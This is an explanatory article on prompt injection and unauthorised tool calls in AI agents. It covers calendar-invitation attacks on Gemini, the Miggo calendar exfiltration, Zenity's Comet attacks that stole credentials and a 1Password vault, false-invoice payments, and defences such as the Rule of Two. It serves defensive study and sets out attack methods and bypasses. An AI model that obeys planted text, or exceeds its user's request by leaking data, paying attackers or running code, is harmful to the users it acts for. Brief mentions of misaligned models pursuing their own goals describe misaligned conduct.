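# Prompt injection and unauthorised tool calls in AI agents with calendar, wallet or shell access

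## How an agent reads text and calls tools

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker places instructions in text that the software will pass to the model, such as an email to summarise or a web page to search, and the model follows them while working on someone else's task. If the software only displays the model's answers, the damage is usually a wrong or embarrassing answer. If it also lets the model send email, run commands or make payments, the attacker's instructions can cause any of those actions to be taken in the victim's name.

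An *agent* is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and read what they return. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, a review of 116 papers, Chu (2026) also requires an agent to keep state from one turn to the next and carry out plans towards a goal. Most personal and coding assistants with tools meet both definitions.

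### The agent loop

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces more tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, which the software represents as an integer. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one pass, including both input and output. The text currently in the window is often called "the context". The model works only from this text and what it learned in training.

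An agent consists of a model and the ordinary software around it, called the *harness*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and agents in general follow the same pattern. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no further tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

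To open a file or send a message, the model produces text in an agreed format, which the harness treats as a request. The model does not perform the action itself, so any permission checks must be in the harness or in the services behind it.

Even the first prompt contains text from several sources. It usually begins with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions of the company that built the product. A list of tools follows, each with a name, a description in plain English and the arguments it accepts, and then the user's request. Codex attaches a role to each message, and Bolin lists the roles in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Tool results arrive as separate items. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the convention that the model should use the content of these results but never obey it.

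The prompt grows with each step. Codex resends the whole conversation every time it queries the model, and each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A calendar entry the agent read at the second step is therefore still in the context at the twentieth, when the model may be choosing a different tool. Codex condenses the history only when it exceeds a set length.

### A summary of tomorrow

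Suppose a user named Ruth has linked an assistant to her calendar and her documents, and asks it for a summary of tomorrow. A harmless run might go like this:

1. The harness builds the first prompt from the system prompt, the definitions of a calendar tool and a document tool, today's date, and Ruth's request.
2. The model produces a tool call that asks for tomorrow's events.
3. The harness checks that the assistant may use the calendar tool, and the calendar service returns three events. Ruth entered the first, a dentist's appointment. Her colleague Tom set up the second, a team meeting. The third is a call with a supplier she has never met, whose invitation carries a note: please look at the attached price list before we speak.
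4. The harness appends all three events to the prompt as text and runs the model again.
5. The model produces a second tool call, to open the price list. The harness carries it out and appends the contents.
6. The model writes a summary of the day, with a line on the supplier's prices. It requests no further tool, and the loop ends.

By the last step the context contains the following.

| Words in the context | Who wrote them | How the harness labels them |
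|---|---|---|
| Standing rules for the assistant | The company that built it | System or developer |
| Tool names and descriptions | The makers of the harness and of each tool | Tool definitions |
| Today's date | The harness | Varies, sometimes user |
| The request for a summary | Ruth | User |
| The two tool calls | The model | Assistant |
| The dentist's appointment | Ruth | Tool result |
| The team meeting | Tom | Tool result |
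| The supplier's invitation, note and price list | The supplier | Tool result |

Ruth asked for a summary and did not ask the assistant to open anything. The supplier's text led to the second tool call. Nothing went wrong here, and Ruth would probably be pleased. A good human secretary would have done the same, and an assistant that ignored every request in a calendar entry would be less useful. The problem is awkward because most users want a more complicated rule than "never act on what a tool result contains".

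The labels in the right-hand column also don't reliably show who wrote the text. They record the channel through which it arrived, and the calendar's channel carried the words of three different people. Text labelled as the user's may not come from the user either. Codex, for example, writes a description of the working directory and inserts it as a user message.

The model receives the parts shown in this table as one long sequence of tokens. The software developer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", and that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from. The sequence also includes the role labels, as special marker tokens around each part, and developers train models to respect them.

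Ye and colleagues tested how well models keep track of these labels. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify each token's label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical under every label, the classifier could only learn the effect of the label itself. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, using the model gpt-oss-20b, and found that the style of the text affected the classifier's output far more than the label did. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. Without any labels, the figure was 83%. When the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as user text, it was 85% again, and the probability of user text was 2%.

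The gardening result comes from one fairly small model, though the team found the same pattern in others. The link between internal activations and behaviour is a correlation. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. These results don't show that labels do nothing, since plain injected commands mostly failed against the models in the same study. However, the researchers suspect that such models have memorised familiar attacks rather than learned to track who is speaking.

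### Connectors and credentials

Ruth's assistant reaches her calendar through a *connector*. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI applications with outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The application acts as a "host" and creates one client for each server it connects to. The server offers tools, data and prompt templates, and can run on the user's own computer or remotely. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification dated 28 July, clients and servers declare on every request which features they support.

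According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, clients are also responsible for maintaining security boundaries between servers. Those boundaries apply to the connections but not to the context, where the harness puts all the servers' tools in one list and their results in one prompt, so text from one server can affect a call to another. Willison objects to MCP for roughly this reason, because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources, some of which hold private data while others bring in text from strangers. Tool descriptions also go into the context, so a connector's author is another source of untrusted text, and Chu lists malicious servers that hide instructions in these descriptions among the known threats. The harness does not necessarily limit what a connector does, either. The sandbox in Codex, which restricts file and network access, covers only the agent's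 own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

Every call also uses somebody's credentials, usually the user's. When Ruth linked her calendar, she granted the assistant an access token. The harness or the connector attaches that token to each request, typically without putting it in the model's context. The calendar service receives a valid request from Ruth's account and cannot distinguish one caused by Ruth's words from one caused by the supplier's. Likewise, a shell command runs with the permissions of the account that started the agent, unless a sandbox restricts them, and a payment draws on whatever key or account the wallet tool holds.

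An agent can do some work without these credentials. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 with a mode in which the agent browses while logged out of the user's accounts. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, recommended that mode for any task that does not require acting inside an account. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts, calls the logged-out mode "very smart" and says "things get scary" in the logged-in mode.

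### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection got its name before agents were common. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples that diverted GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model for developers, from a translation task. The prompt asked for a French translation of a sentence that contained an instruction to drop the task and print a set phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Goodside's examples exploited the way developers were building GPT-3 applications, by joining their own instructions and the user's text into a single string. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*,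 admitted he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it.

Goodside's examples are *direct* prompt injection, in which the person typing into an application supplies text that overrides the developer's instructions. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work, and strangers used direct injection to make it publish, among other things, a threat to overthrow the president. The victim here is the company running the bot.

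In *indirect* prompt injection, the instructions come from a third party, and the model follows them while doing the user's task. The user is the victim and has typed nothing unusual. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most work on the subject still assumed that the attacker was the user. They pointed out that an application that retrieves web pages or emails also retrieves any instructions they contain. An attacker therefore only needs to leave text where the model is likely to read it, and doesn't need access to the victim's system.

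The researchers tried this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text planted in a page steered the conversation, usually for the rest of the session. Bing Chat's filter also let through prompts from the page that it would have stopped if the user had typed them. The attack was weaker on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, because the planted text lost much of its effect inside larger projects. The paper shows that these attacks were possible but does not measure how often they worked.

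*Jailbreaking* differs from prompt injection in that the user is the one trying to defeat the model's rules, typically to get an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Willison, in a post from March 2024, defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. The distinction matters to anyone buying protection because a filter trained on jailbreaks looks for forbidden subjects, and an injected request to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address mentions none.

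Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues, the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. This is defensible because the techniques overlap, as Willison concedes. An attacker can use injection to jailbreak a model, or use a jailbreaking technique to get past a defence against injection. For an agent with access to a calendar or a wallet, knowing who wrote the text and whose interests it works against is more useful than knowing which term applies.

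### What changed once models could act

A person read GPT-3's translations and could ignore a strange one, but an agent's harness carries out its tool calls, often without anyone reading them first. Willison writes that an application with no confidential data and no tools that act in the world can do little harm when someone subverts it, and that the risk grows with each data source or tool its developer connects.

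Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a mock-up built before products of the kind were on sale. The mock-up was a chat application, running on GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model, that could search the web, read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes between sessions. All the tools returned prepared content and none touched a real system. In one test, an incoming email led the model to read the address book and send the same text to the user's contacts, where it could affect any other assistant that read it. In another, the model saved part of the planted text to its notes, and the text took effect again in a later session when the user asked about the previous conversation. Neither result required a flaw in the email or notes tool, since both tools only carried out the calls the model made.

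Chu argues that agents are for this reason a separate security problem, and that filtering inputs and outputs is enough for a model without tools or memory. The claim about filtering is too optimistic, given how regularly people jailbreak ordinary chatbots, but the claim about agents is better supported. Chu says harm can come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take. An email assistant ordinarily reads the address book and sends messages, so a harness that checks each call separately against the user's permissions will allow both.

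## What makes a tool call unauthorised

When the supplier's note led Ruth's assistant to open a price list, the document service checked the access token and returned the file. The token permitted the call, but Ruth had asked only for a summary of her day. "Authorised" can mean that the credential attached to a call permits it, that the user asked for it, or that the user would approve it if she saw it. A call can easily be authorised in one of these senses but not another.

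| Call by Ruth's assistant | Does the credential permit it? | Did Ruth ask for it? | Would she approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tomorrow's events for a summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the supplier's price list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send her calendar to a stranger, following text in an invitation | Yes | No | No |
| Delete an event from Tom's private calendar, at her request | No | Yes | Yes |

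An *unauthorised tool call* is one that the agent's credentials permit but that its user neither asked for nor would approve, such as sending the user's calendar to a stranger. Ordinary access control blocks an attempt to change someone else's events without permission, but it doesn't stop this call, because the assistant is allowed to send the calendar. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority.

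Software can check a credential exactly. Comparing a call with the user's request takes some interpretation of plain English. Whether the user would approve is a hypothetical question, because most calls run without anyone looking at them. The answer may also depend on facts the user doesn't have.

### From the user's task to the attacker's

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an attack as a redirection from the user's task, T_u, to a malicious task, T_m. At step t, the model's context, H_t, consists of T_u, the agent's past actions and its past observations (whatever its tools have returned). The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on H_t. Planted text changes an observation O_t to O_t′, which changes the next context, and the same model may then produce an action that serves T_m. The attack succeeds if the whole sequence of actions, τ, passes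 a test for completion of T_m, written Φ(τ) = 1. In a benchmark, the evaluator tests this by looking for particular tool calls or inspecting the state of the simulated accounts afterwards.

The test Φ covers only the attacker's goal, not the user's wishes. If T_m were "open the price list", the supplier's note would count as a successful attack on Ruth. Only the word "malicious" rules that out, so the formalism depends on a prior judgement about what she would accept.

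A second definition in the same paper applies to single calls. A call is "intent-supported" if the user's task justifies it, given what has happened so far. It is "observation-driven" if producing it took influence from tool results beyond what the task warrants. He and colleagues express that influence as a *control effect*:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

p(c) is the probability that the model makes call c in its actual context. The second term uses the probability of the same call in an imagined context where the tool results supply the same facts but don't steer the model. If a planted sentence raises the chance of a payment from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the control effect is the natural logarithm of 500, about 6.2. If the model would have fetched tomorrow's events either way, the effect is close to zero. The supplier's polite note probably had a large control effect too, since the assistant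 had little other reason to open the price list. Knowing what caused a call helps to find unauthorised ones, but it doesn't show whether Ruth would mind the call.

Attackers can make an agent carry out a malicious task in two ways. In a *control-flow* attack, the malicious task needs a tool that the user's task does not. For example, an agent asked to summarise email might call a payment tool. In a *data-flow* attack, the malicious task uses the same tools as the user's task, but with different arguments. For example, an agent asked to summarise a page and publish the summary might publish the attacker's text instead.

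Removing a tool prevents control-flow attacks that depend on it. If an agent that summarises email has no payment tool, an email cannot make it pay anyone. An agent that publishes content is harder to protect because it needs its publishing tool. The distinction between making an agent call a different tool and changing a tool's arguments also depends on how general the tools are. A shell tool can run any command, so if a task needs the shell, an attacker can do nearly anything else by changing the tool's arguments.

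*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes actions that reach a recipient the user never authorised from actions that carry an attacker's content to a legitimate recipient. The guarantee its defence offers covers only where an action goes, so it would not cover a report sent to the right colleague with a paragraph planted by an attacker.

### The right amount to the wrong account

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to pay a supplier's invoice. The assistant searches her email, opens the invoice, reads the amount and account number, and makes one payment. The amount is right, but the account belongs to an attacker who got a false number into the invoice.

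The user's task and the attacker's task require the same tools in the same order and differ only in the account that receives the money. Ruth's credential permits the payment. She asked for a payment of that amount on that invoice, so a check on the tool's name, or even on the tool and the amount, finds a match, although she did not ask for the money to go to this account. The definition of an unauthorised call therefore has to cover the whole call, including its arguments.

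If a dialogue box showed Ruth the payment, she might well press the button to approve it, because few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. "Would approve" therefore has to mean that she would approve if she knew whose account it was.

A model that reviews the payment can make the same mistake. In one test of SPILLWAY's components, a fixed check refused suspicious calls, and a second model could then reverse the refusals. The second model had to judge whether the user's task implied this recipient and whether the user had requested this action and content. On the task "pay the bill", it approved a transfer to the attacker's account. Lim and colleagues prevented this by adding a filter that removes, among other things, claims that a payee's account has changed. They also barred the reviewer from approving any account that appeared in the removed text.

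*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for accepting a value such as an account number. Integrity means that nobody can have forged the value's origin, and authorisation means that the user has chosen that origin as a source. A cryptographically signed advertisement has integrity, but it is not authorised if the user never asked for it. *ROPE* accepts values from the user's own request and verified identity, from an authenticated source the user named, and from the user's protected records, such as a log of completed transactions. A defence that tracks where data came from can enforce this rule automatically.

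For Ruth, the number from last month's payment would qualify. So would a number in an email from the supplier's authenticated address, if she had named the supplier as the source. But neither requirement guarantees that the number is correct, because an attacker who had taken over the supplier's real mailbox could satisfy both.

### False data without an instruction

Ruth's invoice contained a false number but no command, a kind of fraud that also works on human bookkeepers. The usual definition of indirect prompt injection requires a model to follow untrusted content as an instruction, so the payment is an unauthorised tool call but not clearly a prompt injection.

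Researchers increasingly file such cases under prompt injection anyway. *SPA* (2026) includes attacks in which the agent follows the sequence of actions the user intended while an attacker's bank account becomes the destination, and points out that no explicit malicious instruction is necessary. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, go further and define a separate category. They divide the context into instructions I, trusted data D_T and untrusted data D_U. Trusted data includes details that the tool itself generates, such as the sender field of an email. Untrusted data includes the email's body. The attacker adds some text, D_A, to the untrusted part. The two kinds of attack then look like this:

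- Instruction injection: LLM(I, D_T, D_U + D_A) ≈ LLM(I + D_A, D_T, D_U)
- Data injection: LLM(I, D_T, D_U + D_A) ≈ LLM(I, D_T + D_A, D_U)

In the first line, the model treats the attacker's text almost as part of its instructions and takes up the attacker's task. In the second, it treats that text almost as trusted data and continues with the user's task, but relies on false information, for example about who sent a message.

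The difference matters for defences that try to keep instructions and data apart. Choi and colleagues found that, against leading agent defences, instruction injection succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time and data injection up to 50.0% of the time. The 50.0% figure is a maximum and doesn't describe a typical defence, but it shows that a system can resist nearly all injected instructions and still act on information an attacker has planted.

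The invoice requires even less deception than their attacks. Ruth's request already gives the assistant a reason to use whatever account number the invoice contains, so the assistant does not need to mistake that number for trusted data. A filter that searches for instructions will not find any in the invoice.

### Requests that leave the action open

The request "take care of it" doesn't by itself determine what the user wants done. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a case in which those words and a malicious calendar event were enough to run code on the user's computer.

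*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A fully specified request names the action and all its details, such as a request to change an address that includes the new address. Other requests name the action but leave the agent to find the details, such as a request to pay the bill in a given file. The most open requests leave the action itself to the content, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

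They compared these kinds of request on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in settings such as banking and travel. With no defence in place, a fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the request left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 83.3%, 54.6% and 36.2%. Both models are small by current standards, and the same attack succeeded 0.3% of the time overall against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gap between kinds of request is more informative than the absolute rates.

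An open-ended request authorises only some of the actions that could follow from it. The defence by He and colleagues excludes cases where the user has let outside content fully determine the action or a critical argument. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file can simply add an item. The defence still applies when the user gives outside content a limited choice. If the user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't, the page may legitimately decide between Alice and Bob, but an email to Carol would be an attack. In their tests, He and colleagues left out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either because of this exclusion or because the attack involved no tools.

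That limit is sensible for a defence that detects calls going beyond the request, because no item on the list goes beyond "complete the list". But it poorly reflects what the user wants, since Ruth would refuse a transfer to a stranger however it got onto her list. Read literally, the definition of an unauthorised call may not cover this transfer, because she did ask for every item. Her request is better read as covering only the items she had reason to expect. Likewise, "take care of it", when said about a meeting, covers accepting or moving the meeting but not running a program.

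### When no attacker is present

Agents can also exceed their tasks without a prompt injection. If Ruth asks her assistant to remove duplicate events, it might delete a weekly meeting because two entries looked alike. Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. An honest mistake might be treating a shared resource as one used only for testing. Anthropic's approach is to block the action in all four cases.

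By the definition above, deleting the meeting was an unauthorised tool call, but it doesn't fit the formal scheme in *AttriGuard*. There is no T_m. The call is not intent-supported, because the user's task does not justify it, and it is not observation-driven, because no tool result steered the model towards it.

Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate safety problems and worries more about injection. Separating them makes sense because an attacker can choose the most damaging target, which an accident would hit only by chance, and can change the text and try again when an attempt fails.

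Some systems judge a call by its consequences rather than by whether it was authorised. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier in the company's coding agent tries to block calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. This test can catch both accidents and attacks, but on its own it would not distinguish a payment to Ruth's supplier from a payment to a thief, since both send money outside the user's environment and may be hard to reverse.

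### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Judging every call is difficult, so two well-known rules limit what an agent is able to do. Willison described the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025, warning that an attacker can easily trick an agent that combines its three features into sending out private data. He advised users to avoid the combination entirely. To avoid the most serious consequences, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) limits an agent to "no more than two" of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

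| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | "Exposure to untrusted content" | A: "can process untrustworthy inputs" |
| What the agent can reach | "Access to your private data" | B: "can have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| What it can do | "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data" | C: "can change state or communicate externally" |

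Meta's rule makes an exception when a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context window. In that case the agent must not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

Meta's rule draws on the trifecta and on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for browser code that handles untrustworthy inputs, uses an unsafe programming language or runs with high privilege. Each part of the trifecta falls within the matching part of Meta's rule, so an agent with the full trifecta has A, B and C. An agent can also have all three without having the full trifecta.

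A wallet agent shows the difference most clearly. Suppose it can read and pay invoices from strangers but has no access to emails, contacts or other private data. The trifecta is incomplete because there is nothing confidential to steal, yet an attacker can still take money by planting a false account number. Under Meta's rule, the wallet is a sensitive system and a payment changes state, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. The wallet's signing key could count as private data, but the attacker doesn't need to see it if the wallet tool will use it.

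Willison (2025) acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers*, writing that the trifecta "only covers the risk of data exfiltration", and welcomed Meta's addition of changes of state. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in an analysis of the personal agent OpenClaw, widened the trifecta's third condition to include acting on external services. A payment meets that condition, but the first condition still requires private data, so the wider version doesn't cover this wallet agent either.

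The same comparison applies to calendar and shell agents, whose risk varies with what else they can do. In each case below, the agent reads text from strangers.

| Agent | Full trifecta? | All of A, B and C? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar agent that only displays a plain summary | No | No, only A and B |
| Calendar agent that can also send email | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar agent that can delete events but contact nobody | No | Yes |
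| Wallet agent with no private data | No | Yes |
| Shell agent with the user's files and network access | Yes | Yes |
| Shell agent with the user's files and no network access | No | Yes |
| Shell agent with network access, in a sandbox that holds nothing of value | No | No, only A and C |

Willison counts loading an image, or even offering the user a link to click, as a possible way to send data out.

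Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state, such as the sandboxed shell agent, could do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what a developer counts as sensitive. A developer who thinks only of confidential files could leave out a wallet, or a calendar whose deletion would badly disrupt Ruth's week.

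Neither rule depends on how the request is worded, although the AutoDojo results suggest that wording matters. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, told Atlas users that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than asking it to "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed". The browser may have the same powers in both cases.

Meta applies its rule to a travel assistant that searches the web and holds a user's private information. It proposes that a person confirm every reservation or deposit, but warns that users may approve a warning without checking it. If Ruth were asked to confirm her invoice, the amount on the screen would be correct, and she could catch the fraud only if she had a trustworthy account number to compare with the one shown.

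## Calendar access: invitations that reach other tools

An invitation from a supplier Ruth had never met appeared on her calendar. Calendar services accept invitations from strangers because people need to arrange meetings with them. Anyone who knows her email address may therefore be able to put text where her assistant will read it.

Google Calendar lets users choose whether invitations appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, argue that most people probably keep the default setting and don't know the risk. Google warns users who pick the known-senders option that senders may learn they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. Even that option lets through invitations from colleagues, bosses and spouses, who may have the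 strongest motive to find out where someone is.

A malicious event can also stay on the calendar after a filter removes the email that delivered it, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*. In October 2026, email security companies warned of a sharp rise in malicious invitations. TechSpot's *PSA* treats these invitations as phishing, which is aimed at people, but text meant for an assistant can arrive the same way. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies a planted event as a persistent attack that depends on retrieval. The text may take effect whenever the user asks the assistant about their events.

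Those questions are among the most common that people ask an assistant. To answer one, it reads the titles and often the descriptions of every event in the period, including text that a person would skim or ignore. Emails, shared documents and web pages can carry an attack too, and Zenity Labs stresses in its *PerplexedBrowser* post on local files that the calendar "is not a special case". The calendar is attractive to an attacker because strangers can write to it, what they write stays there, and the user will soon ask about it.

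### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

In early 2025, Nassi and colleagues used their own accounts to test three assistants that run on Google's Gemini model: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. Most of the attacks began with an invitation whose title contained instructions. When the user asked about upcoming events, the title entered the model's context along with the titles of genuine meetings.

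Google had designed the system to contain this kind of problem. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and assigns parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and the phone. Only the orchestrator may start another agent, and each agent has its own private context. But the orchestrator receives each agent's output, and the calendar agent's output includes event titles, so the planted title reached the component that could start all the others. In most of the demonstrations, the harmful action came after the user's next ordinary message, such as one thanking Gemini for the summary.

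Nassi and colleagues sorted 14 scenarios into five classes and gave each scenario a risk rating.

| Class | How it works | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Planted text changes Gemini's answers in the current session | Abusive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Planted text enters Gemini's saved information and affects later sessions | Disinformation (low) |
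| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Text that one agent read causes another agent to act | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another application on an Android phone | Starting a download (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking emails (critical), a worm (critical) |

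The paper describes demonstrations of 11 of these. In the spam test, Gemini recommended an investment and offered a link to it. The researchers inferred the phishing scenario from this test, since the link could have led to a fake login page instead. They reasoned that a worm could spread by combining the email leak with new messages to the victim's contacts. For disinformation, they relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration.

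In one of the researchers' apartments, a calendar invitation led Gemini to open the windows and turn on the boiler. In another test, the phone opened Zoom and streamed video of the user to the attacker's meeting. Other tests leaked small amounts of data. One sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server, and another sent the subject line of an email. The email leak and a second version of the Zoom test started from a malicious email instead of an invitation.

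To rate the risks, the team adapted a standard from the car industry. A scenario's impact is the highest of its scores for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and the interaction required from the user. The team describes scores of 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 for most of the attacks. These average 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The likelihood rating measures how easy an attack is to mount, not how often anyone tries it or how often Gemini complies. The paper gives no success rates.

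The researchers conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although the figure from their own list is 10 of 14, or 71%. They estimate that the six most serious risks would drop to medium if Google adopted a set of defences they propose, such as checks on agents' outputs and user confirmation before outside data can trigger another agent. This estimate depends on likelihood scores of 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. Their average is 1.17, just below the 1.2 limit for "unlikely", so one more point on any factor would return all six risks to high. The researchers chose the scores by judgement, on the assumption that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, advanced expertise, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months.

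Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to respond. In a statement reprinted in the paper, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products. Google also said that it had fixed the issues. It added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and classifiers that look for injected instructions, then reran the original attacks and many variations to check the result. Google had described similar protections before, but the researchers note that these either failed or were not yet in place during their tests.

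### Private meetings copied into a new event

In January 2026, the application security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Gemini that needed no other application or device. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and created a new event with the summary in its description, but the user saw only a harmless answer.

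The attacker used the calendar both to deliver the instructions and to retrieve the data. The assistant only read events and created one, so a check for unfamiliar websites or unexpected use of another agent would have found nothing. Both actions are normal for a calendar assistant, which means that an assistant limited to one calendar can have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. In SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo calls the planted text "plausible as a user request" and argues that filters based on simple patterns are inadequate against such text.

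Miggo showed that Gemini would write the summary into a new event. The attacker could read it only if the victim's sharing settings let them see that event. Miggo said the event was visible to the attacker "in many enterprise calendar configurations", a condition that SecurityWeek leaves out.

Google confirmed the vulnerability and addressed it. The user confirmations it had announced in 2025 were meant to cover "potentially risky operations involving Workspace data", which includes calendar data. The harm came from what Gemini wrote in the event and who could see it, but creating an event may have seemed too ordinary to count as risky. Most users would object to an assistant that asked for approval every time it created one.

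### Accepting a meeting in Comet

Comet is a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent that can click, type and navigate for the user. On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026), a company that sells security products for AI agents, disclosed two attacks on it. Zenity calls the wider family of attacks on such browsers PleaseFix. In these attacks, the attacker persuades the agent rather than a person. The name refers to ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message persuades a person to run a harmful command.

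Zenity's researchers set up two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and put a file of dummy credentials on the victim's computer. The attacker's account sent the victim an invitation to a job interview. Its description listed a visit to an outside website as a step in accepting the meeting. When the victim asked Comet to accept the invitation, Comet visited the website and followed further instructions there. It browsed the computer's folders, opened the credentials file and sent the contents to the attacker's server by loading a web address that contained them.

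Each step looked like part of the task the victim had given the agent. Zenity Labs call this "intent collision", meaning that the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. The attack took less than a minute, according to Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* summary. Comet displayed a warning in one version, but only after the data had been sent, and displayed none in the other version, which ran in the background.

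The researchers could send the invitation to their own test account as often as they liked and revise the text after each failure. They say this eventually made the invitation work reliably with a wide range of requests, and that an attacker could then use the finished version on a real target in a single attempt. They don't publish the number of attempts or a success rate to support the claim of reliability.

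Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* post on 1Password describes the second attack, which also began with an invitation. 1Password, a password manager, requires both a password and a long Secret Key on a new device, so a stolen password alone is of little use. But in the configuration Zenity tested, once the user had signed in, the browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to the 1Password website. Comet could therefore open the vault without defeating any of 1Password's protections.

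In the first demonstration, Comet found a stored login, revealed its password and sent it to the attacker. In the second, it changed the 1Password account's password and sent the attacker the email address and Secret Key that go with it. Multi-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from logging in to the account, and a company's single sign-on system could have prevented the password change. Neither would have stopped Comet from reading passwords in a vault that was already open.

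Zenity showed that an attacker could steal a dummy file, steal a stored login and take over an account. It also inferred what might follow in a company, such as entry to code repositories and cloud systems with stolen keys. The inference is reasonable, since people do keep such keys in files and password managers.

The repairs to Comet took several attempts:

- On 22 October 2025, Zenity reported the file attack.
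- On 23 January 2026, Perplexity issued a fix that prevented the agent from opening addresses that lead to local files, whatever the prompt.
- On 27 January, Zenity found that another way of writing the address got around it.
- On 11 February, Perplexity issued a second patch, which Zenity confirmed two days later.

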